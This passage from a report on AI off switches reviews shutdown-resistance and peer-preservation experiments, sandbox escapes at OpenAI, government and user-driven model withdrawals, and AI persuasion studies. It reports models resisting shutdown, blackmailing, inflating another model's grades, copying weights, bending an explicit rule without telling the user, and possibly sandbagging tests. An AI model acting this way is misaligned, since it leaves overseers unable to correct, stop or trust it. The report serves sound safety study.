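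The evidence that models prefer to keep running is weaker. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. But Palisade thought the warning was unrealistic and suspected that the models took the situation for fiction, in which case they may have been imitating stories about machines that fight for their lives. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda threatened to wipe Gemini, it complied every time. Both results would make sense if models have a mild preference to keep running that a clear instruction overrides, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that such a preference is possible.

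Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments are harder to explain by conflicting orders. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would pursue the same aims, yet most of the models tested still resorted to blackmail. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including self-preservation, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up. Google DeepMind published a more reassuring result in March 2026. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's researchers found almost no scheming for self-preservation when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never use prompts that do.

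People disagree about how reassuring it is if a model resists shutdown only because it has an unfinished task. In the discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic argued that this is exactly what the theory of self-preservation predicts, since a model given a different task each day would keep rediscovering the same reason to stay on. One of the authors replied that a goal set by the user is much less dangerous than one a model carries from one situation to the next, because the user can add a rule that shutdown always comes first.

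The critic predicted that telling the models to obey the user's intent would not stop them resisting shutdown, and that the instructions would have to mention shutdown explicitly. The author agreed, arguing that a model in such a strange situation can't tell what the user intends. If they are right, a prompt can fix the failures that developers foresee, but may do little about the rest.

### Models that protect other models

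In the Palisade experiment, the model doing the task was the one facing shutdown. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would protect another model without being told to. They gave it a job, such as grading the other model's work or managing its files, that would lead to the other model's shutdown if done faithfully. A drive to complete the task would therefore favour letting the shutdown happen.

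All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model. Five were American: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other three, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7, came from Chinese companies. Some inflated the other model's marks, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere. Rates of protective behavior reached 99 percent in some conditions and were higher when the other model had been cooperative. According to Kahn, Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials when it knew of another model, compared with 1 percent when it did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly, refusing the task as unethical and asking for an appeals process. An open refusal still gets in the way of a shutdown, but the people in charge know about it.

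Critics suspect that the experimental set-up produced the result and that the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter replied that her team "never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation" (quoted in anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*). The team has since extended the experiments in *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, adding explicit instructions to comply and a dilemma in which saving the other model harms a trusted human partner.

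*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026) independently repeated the main experiments on five of the models, with 50 runs in each condition. It confirmed that models favour their colleagues, especially cooperative ones, but could not confirm how often they do so. Its figures for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash without changing their setup, they also got different results. Google may have altered the service in the meantime, so a published rate may not describe the model that customers use a few months later.

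The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose his job after a bad mark. Models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which makes loyalty among machines an unlikely explanation. The models may instead be applying a lesson about avoiding harm too broadly, one explanation Potter's team had suggested. Whatever the reason, a monitoring model that softens its reports to protect another model would deprive people of the warning they need to order a shutdown.

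### Newer models

The replication found that some of this behaviour persists in Kimi K3, the successor to one of the models in the original study. Kimi K3's chain of thought usually included a statement that protecting the other model conflicted with its instructions, followed by reasons for doing it anyway. This makes the behaviour hard to attribute to confusion about what the user wanted.

Results published since mid-2026 for the leading American models are less directly relevant to shutdown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored internal responses, about as often as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model made these attempts to complete the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, and that its monitoring found no long-running effort to evade oversight.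 Anthropic also had another model test Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated situations. Opus 5 had the best overall alignment scores of the models compared, but ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5.

One incident in the system card resembles the dispute over Palisade's prompts. Opus 5 fetched a web page using a method its instructions expressly forbade. In its reasoning, it first called the rule unambiguous, then settled on a narrower reading because the stricter one would have left some questions unanswerable. It did not tell the user. The model seems to have invented the ambiguity to finish the task, so ambiguity and a drive to complete tasks may not be fully separate explanations. A reading of its internal state suggested that it was considering how a grader would judge the action, though this was not a training exercise.

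OpenAI compared how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol obeyed several kinds of restriction. In one test, a second model had just blocked an action as unsafe. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the decision in 5 percent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. In another test, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems alongside easier targets that were off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the off-limits targets in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none.

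This is real progress in obeying limits, particularly after the intrusion at Hugging Face. It does not show how Astra or Opus 5 would do on Palisade's test, because a model that accepts a block on one action can often finish its job in a permitted way, but a model that accepts shutdown cannot finish at all. OpenAI revised its system card on 9 September to stress that a test without failures does not show that the model is reliable in other situations.

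Models' written statements about being corrected are also mixed. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Anthropic reported that the model generally endorsed the document setting out its intended values, with some reservations about the section on corrigibility. These reservations suggest that training had not produced complete agreement with corrigibility, but they are weak evidence about what a model would do if ordered to stop.

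### From staged tests to a superintelligent system

A single clear case of resistance shows that ordinary training can unintentionally produce a model that interferes with its own shutdown. It doesn't show how common such models are or what they would do if much more were at stake. Thorstad points out that the models in Palisade's experiment risked no significant harm by finishing their mathematical problems. A model that ignores a shutdown to finish a few problems might still accept one that would prevent a disaster.

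The results also don't show a simple trend with capability. Palisade found the most resistance in the strongest models it tested, but in the replication of the peer-preservation study, larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected other models less. Developers also keep changing how they train models, so extrapolating from either set of results would be a poor way to predict how a superintelligence would behave.

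Compliance is at least as hard to extrapolate. Current models often suspect that they are being tested, and resisting in a test would usually gain them nothing lasting. A far more capable system might accept every shutdown in tests because it recognised them as tests or judged that resistance would fail. Its record would then be the same as that of a system that sincerely accepts shutdown. The AI newsletter Transformer drew attention to OpenAI's admission that it would probably not catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly in tests. OpenAI has not shown that Astra does this in its safety tests, though Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at the company, said he was very worried about it.

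Even a model that sincerely accepts shutdown may sometimes resist it. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That risk is small for one agent, but if an operator had to stop 1,200 agents, roughly the number that exchanged messages before the Hugging Face intrusion, a 0.3 percent rate would leave three or four running on average. A 2 percent rate, which Grok 4 showed under the firmest instruction Palisade gave it, would leave an average of 24. A few remaining agents might be easy to deal with, unless they also tended to protect the others.

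Developers could learn more by varying the task, the wording and what would be lost by stopping, and by ordering real shutdowns during ordinary work, when a model has less reason to suspect a test. If the model stopped when told to, developers could also see how well its users manage without it.

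## Two stops that were carried out: Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's training runs

Laboratory tests of shutdown involve no customers, and little is lost when the model stops. In 2026, two leading developers stopped models or training runs that they would have preferred to continue. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model from every user three days after its release. Between July and October, OpenAI halted parts of its training more than once and shelved a release. Nobody has reported that any of these models tried to prevent the stop, so the cases are mostly evidence about how far a stop can reach, what is lost when it happens, and whether companies will stop something that earns them money.

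### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) blocked work that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

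Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to senior officials, according to Axios reporting summarised by the law firm Steptoe. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said this included foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

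Anthropic disabled both models for everyone the same day, in less than seven hours. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time a government intervened to suspend general access to a model.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not block only the foreign nationals the order covered, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because US export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Steptoe points out that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals affected.

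Many requests also come from software rather than a person typing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's advice to clients, warned that foreign employees might reach the models through internal tools or agents that send requests automatically. A developer can usually see which company's account a request comes from, but not which employee triggered it.

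A stop ordered for safety could face the same difficulty, because an operator can spare only the users it can identify. If a government wanted to halt a dangerous system but keep hospitals connected, someone would need to know beforehand which accounts belonged to hospitals and which software from other companies the hospitals relied on. Without that information, the operator would have to choose between cutting off everyone and leaving the system partly running.

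### What customers lost and what replaced it

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the obvious substitute was Claude Opus 4.8, its previous leading model. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every tool that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, then disable it or reroute its requests. The firm added that switching models might require a review, because a company may have promised customers to handle data in a certain way or may have to validate a new model before using it.

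Three days gave people very little time to become dependent on Fable 5. Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure counts everyone who could use it, whether or not they needed it. However, Greenberg Traurig noticed that some companies' software adopts the newest model automatically, so a business process could have started running on Fable 5 without anyone deciding that it should.

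The stop did have drawbacks. Security specialists led by Alex Stamos complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. Customers outside the United States learned that they could lose a model at a few hours' notice because of a decision they had no say in. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, noted that no British developer offered a model that could compete with Fable 5.

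Opus 4.8 was a good fallback for this order, but a wider order could have removed it too, because it came from the same company and was subject to the same government. A customer who wanted protection against that would have had to keep another model ready, either one from another country or one running on the customer's own computers.

### The dispute over whether to stop

Anthropic complied but argued that the order was a mistake. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way to bypass the safeguards, and that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a bypass. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases of frontier models. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

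Mishcon de Reya found this defence awkward because Anthropic had promoted its Mythos-class models as exceptionally powerful and dangerous, and was now saying that what Amazon had extracted was commonplace. The two claims are compatible if the method reached only the model's ordinary abilities, as Anthropic says it did. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin. By its account, the Amazon researchers bypassed the blocks on harmless requests but did not reach the model's dangerous abilities.

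Anthropic's later tests support this. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the results. If the results are right, the order gave little protection against the technique that had prompted it, because an attacker could have used another model that was still on sale.

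The government also had supporters, including Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, whom Steptoe quotes as calling the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". Officials who hear of a possible danger may reasonably want to stop a model before they examine the evidence, particularly when the model is three days old. That policy does much more harm once people rely on the model, because each false alarm then interrupts their work.

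### What changed before access returned

On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old safeguards did, and within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered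 both extremely strong.

According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence because it had agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases future models. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for testing. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

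Three of the four conditions for a successful stop were easy to meet. Anthropic could cut off access to the model because it held the weights and had not published them, although it also had to restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft afterwards. The model did nothing to prevent its withdrawal. People could do without Fable 5 because it was new and older models could do most of the same work. The fourth condition, recognising that there was something to stop, was in doubt because the government and Anthropic disagreed about it. The government's order worked anyway, which shows that a government can halt a commercial model without first persuading its developer.

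### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's stops were voluntary and narrower. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that it had paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks because staff had seen new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

A larger pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what else could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced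 these measures on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI continued some other research and its work on products for customers during the pause, and OpenAI later said that the pause "did not halt all research". The company did not mention pausing pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. After the two weeks, it went on with smaller training runs under stricter controls but held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

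OpenAI was also delaying GPT-6 Astra, which had not taken part in the intrusion. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be able to carry out advanced cyberattacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models for this reason. OpenAI kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. It released the model on 3 September.

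### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls failed within weeks. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to have no internet access sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. No serious harm seems to have followed, but the response should worry anyone who expects to rely on an off switch.

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). A staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reported. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert presumably applied here,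 in which case staff overran it by about two hours.

This time the problem was recognized, but stopping the run was slow, even though it should have been as easy to halt as the tests behind the Hugging Face intrusion. An automatic shutdown that nobody has tested under realistic conditions may fail for ordinary reasons. The delay of two and a half hours did not matter much here, but a similar delay could have mattered during that intrusion.

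OpenAI then stopped training with tools on its most capable models. Micah Carroll, who leads work on preparedness at the company, wrote in a post, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Inference means running a model to produce output, so this could be taken to include ChatGPT. But OpenAI later described what it had restarted as "internal inference", so the products it was already selling very probably stayed available throughout.

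The cause and date of this pause are not entirely clear. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, linked the pause to summer incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September, and said the decision came hours after the disclosure. OpenAI's technical report, which is better evidence of the reason, instead attributes the pause to the breach of 20 September.

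The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's own count of 11 days, which would put the start on the day of the breach. Counted from the announcement, the pause lasted six days. Before restarting, OpenAI said it wanted to confirm the repair and carry out further tests, so it set teams of AI agents to try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. It abandoned the model responsible for the breach and will not resume training it.

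OpenAI disclosed all this on 23 October, about three weeks after training had restarted. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reported on a separate pilot review earlier in the year, in which METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

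During the September pause, news also emerged that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), said that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Customers lost no service they already had, since they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

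| Stop in 2026 | What stopped | What kept running | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All customers' access | Anthropic's other models | 1 July for Fable 5, after 19 days |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and some use of tools in research | Some other research, and work on products | After two weeks for most training, and on 28 August for the largest run |
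| OpenAI's September pause | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models with tools | Very probably, all products on sale | 1 October, except for one abandoned model |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | GPT-6 Astra and older products | No new date known |

### Orders and voluntary pauses

The government's order removed a product that people were already paying for, and Anthropic could not restore it until officials agreed. OpenAI itself decided what to stop, what counted as a sufficient fix and when to restart. It knew far more about its systems than any official did, and could pause particular jobs without disrupting customers. But outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of most of this, and for three weeks in October they could not easily have known that the second pause was over.

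An order is harder for a company to weaken, but the officials who issue it may be poorly informed or have other motives. Mishcon de Reya noted that the Fable 5 order came during a long dispute between Anthropic and the administration, and that its purpose may not have been purely regulatory. The order also concerned foreigners' access to a model that someone might misuse, and had little to do with a model escaping human control. In September, when OpenAI's agents had been acting outside their instructions, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A government that can order a stop may still decline to do so when the danger is loss of control rather than misuse.

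### Whether commercial incentives prevent stopping

A common argument is that AI companies will never stop, because a company that stops loses money and falls behind its competitors. Anthropic relied on part of this argument in February 2026, when it withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. Axios quoted the company's concern about what would happen if one developer paused and the others did not.

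OpenAI's behaviour contradicts the strongest version of the argument. It delayed its flagship model and held up its largest training run, and said that the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its expanded monitoring alone uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI did this without waiting for competitors to do the same, and nobody is known to have ordered it.

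Pausing for a few weeks may also have made commercial sense for OpenAI. It had just broken into another company's systems, lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down, and a further intrusion could have exposed it to lawsuits or new regulation. Pausing would be harder if the company had private evidence of a danger but there was no public scandal and a competitor was about to release a better model.

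Incentives may also affect how soon a company restarts. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later a model got out through a different gap in the company's controls. Kahn concluded that the earlier improvements had been insufficient. This doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried for commercial reasons, since some flaws appear only when a system is running. But when OpenAI's agents deliberately searched for ways out in September, they found several within days, which suggests that a longer, more thorough search in August would have been worthwhile.

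The companies' choices about what to stop are the clearest sign of commercial pressure. OpenAI halted training, internal use and a future release while its existing products continued to earn money. Anthropic withdrew a product that was on sale only because the government required it, three days after the product's release. In these cases, neither company voluntarily withdrew a model that customers had built their work around. A superintelligent system that society depended on would be such a model. To switch it off, its developer would have to give up current income as well as future sales, while customers pressed for the service to continue.

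## Users and agencies that resisted losing a model: GPT-4o and Claude in the US government

Customers have already pressed a company to bring back a model it had switched off. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because of their protests. In 2026, the US government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon allowed up to six months for the change. The Claude case is much weaker evidence of dependence than the GPT-4o case.

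### The removal and return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and some users grew attached to its warm, people-pleasing style. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and testimonials. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers after users "pushed back hard". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" before any final retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

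On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It had since made newer models friendlier and more adjustable, and only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

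Even this retirement happened in stages. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. The company made no immediate change for developers whose own software used the model.

The 0.1 percent figure is for January 2026, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the model back the previous August. It may also understate GPT-4o's popularity among people who could still choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so if its total included free users, the share among subscribers was higher. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of subscribers. Even 0.1 percent would be 100,000 people if 100 million used ChatGPT on a given day.

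### What the protesters had lost

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. After Lai removed advertisements and duplicates, 1,482 posts from 381 accounts remained, and two researchers coded all of them. About 27 percent of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13 percent described practical reliance on it, some of them from people who had built their working methods around it. About 6 percent did both.

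Users attached to GPT-4o often did not accept GPT-5 as a replacement, however capable it was. One had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui". Others said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety or depression. Whether a fallback is adequate therefore depends partly on how people feel about it, so a company cannot judge this by comparing the two models' abilities alone.

The percentages describe the protest, not ChatGPT's users in general. The 381 accounts averaged about four posts each, and some were automated. People who post under a protest hashtag are probably more upset than most users, and they may exaggerate for an audience. Lai also did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

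A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted roughly 57,400 posts by theme. About 15 percent concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users trusted the company. Another 10 percent or so concerned users' rights and AI governance.

Lai found that demands about rights or fair treatment were most common when people felt OpenAI had coerced them. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 percent made such demands, compared with 15 percent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Thirty-one posts are too few to establish much, but if the pattern is real, an emergency shutdown would provoke more of these demands than a planned retirement, because the operator could not give users a choice or much warning.

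### How a small group reversed the decision

The protesters had advantages that did not depend on their numbers. OpenAI still held the weights, so it could restore the model quickly. The people who wanted it back cared a great deal, and many of them paid for the service. Other users had no reason to campaign against its return because they lost nothing by it. If 100,000 subscribers each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 million a year, which would give OpenAI a good reason to keep an old model available for a while.

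Lai also uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which means leaving an organisation, and voice, which means staying to complain. Someone who likes a product's features can exit by finding a rival with similar ones, but users who believed that their companion existed only in GPT-4o saw no substitute, so they could only put pressure on OpenAI.

OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o as part of a product update, not in response to a danger, so it could easily give in to users who wanted the model back. A company that thought a model was dangerous would have more reason to refuse, and more of its users would probably accept the loss, but attached users might not believe the warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers the attachment itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This can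 happen without any intent on the model's part, as long as the model is good at something people value.

OpenAI prepared the final retirement better, giving people six months to move to newer models, which it was making more like GPT-4o. Copying the warmth that people missed made GPT-4o easier to retire, but may also make the newer models harder to give up. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), an exploratory study of early reactions in different languages, argues that regulators have a limited time to control such models' behaviour before attachment spreads. Butler made much the same point about timing in 1872.

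Lai recommends that companies plan for retiring a model by offering archives, continued access to old models or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Continued access would be no use in an emergency shutdown, because it requires keeping the model running. Archives and transfers would help if the company had built them beforehand.

### The order to stop using Claude

GPT-4o's users wanted to keep a model that its developer was withdrawing, whereas in the dispute over Claude, a customer ordered the removal and the developer, Anthropic, went to court. Federal contractors had worked with Claude since 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic won a contract worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, but the department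 wanted to be free to use it for anything lawful.

Most of the dates below come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and from Mondaq's legal briefing for contractors, *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" |
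| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces that the company is a supply-chain risk |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives two formal designations, each under a different law |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most |
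| 26 March | A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 27 August | Lin rules that one designation is illegal and permanently blocks it |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

The two final rulings can both stand. Lin found that the government had used the first designation to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that she accepted the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". But *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the department could not turn a contract dispute into a campaign to cut Anthropic off from other agencies and from contractors' unrelated business.

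The appeals court considered a different law, under which it thought Anthropic's motives did not matter. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions.

After the September ruling, the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems and could bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The ruling did not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. By April, the government had issued no government-wide directions for carrying out Trump's instruction to all agencies. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

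### Whether the Pentagon depended on Claude

Some official statements and actions suggest that Claude was hard to replace. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months "to allow a seamless transition". The 180-day limit expired on 2 September, but on 26 September ETV Bharat described the removal as still under way. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin noted that this would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and that officials had kept talking to the company about using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

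None of this shows that the Pentagon depended on Claude. Large organisations often need months to replace ordinary software, and the litigation may have complicated the timetable. A threat to compel supply may have been a bargaining move, and an agency may want access to a stronger new model even if it could manage without the old one. Showing dependence would require evidence that particular classified or operational work would have failed without Claude and that no replacement was ready. The orders and rulings do not contain that evidence, so this case does not prove that a government would be unable to switch off an AI system.

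The contractual dispute was over who decides how the military may use a model it has bought, not over technical difficulty. Politics also played a part, since Lin found in her ruling that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic. If the department thought Claude was dangerous, 180 days would be a very long time to leave it running, but a phase-out that began with this dispute is little evidence of how fast the department would act in that case.

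The appeals court's reasoning is more relevant to off switches because it describes a customer that saw the developer's power over the model as a danger. The court said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models already deployed in national security systems, so it could not simply have turned those copies off from outside.

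This makes sense for the Pentagon, since no army wants a supplier to be able to disable its equipment in a war. But other customers that rely heavily on AI, including those that run power, water or financial systems, may want the same protection. If they got it, the developer could not shut down their copies, and would have to persuade each customer to act if it discovered a dangerous fault.

### Hinton's argument about persuasion

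Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize, expects a superintelligent system to argue for its own survival, which GPT-4o and Claude did not have to do. In September 2026, he told CNN that a kill switch would not work in the long run because such a system could "persuade the people in charge of the switch not to pull the switch" (reported by Business Today). He made a similar prediction in 2023, saying that AI systems would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Hogg, 2023, *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*).

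The argument assumes that the system has some reason to avoid being stopped, that it can communicate with the people who decide whether to stop it, and that it is persuasive enough to change what they do. If all three hold, the system could avoid being stopped by persuading those people not to use the switch, and inspections of the switch would find no fault.

The best evidence on the third assumption comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experts competed against AI to persuade members of the public taking part in online studies.

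In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with an AI model or a human without being told which. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they produced (points) | AI's further advantage (points) |
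|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI.

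In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

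When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The decline is reassuring about elections, but it would not help in an emergency, where the system would need to persuade someone for only a few minutes.

### Persuading a trained operator

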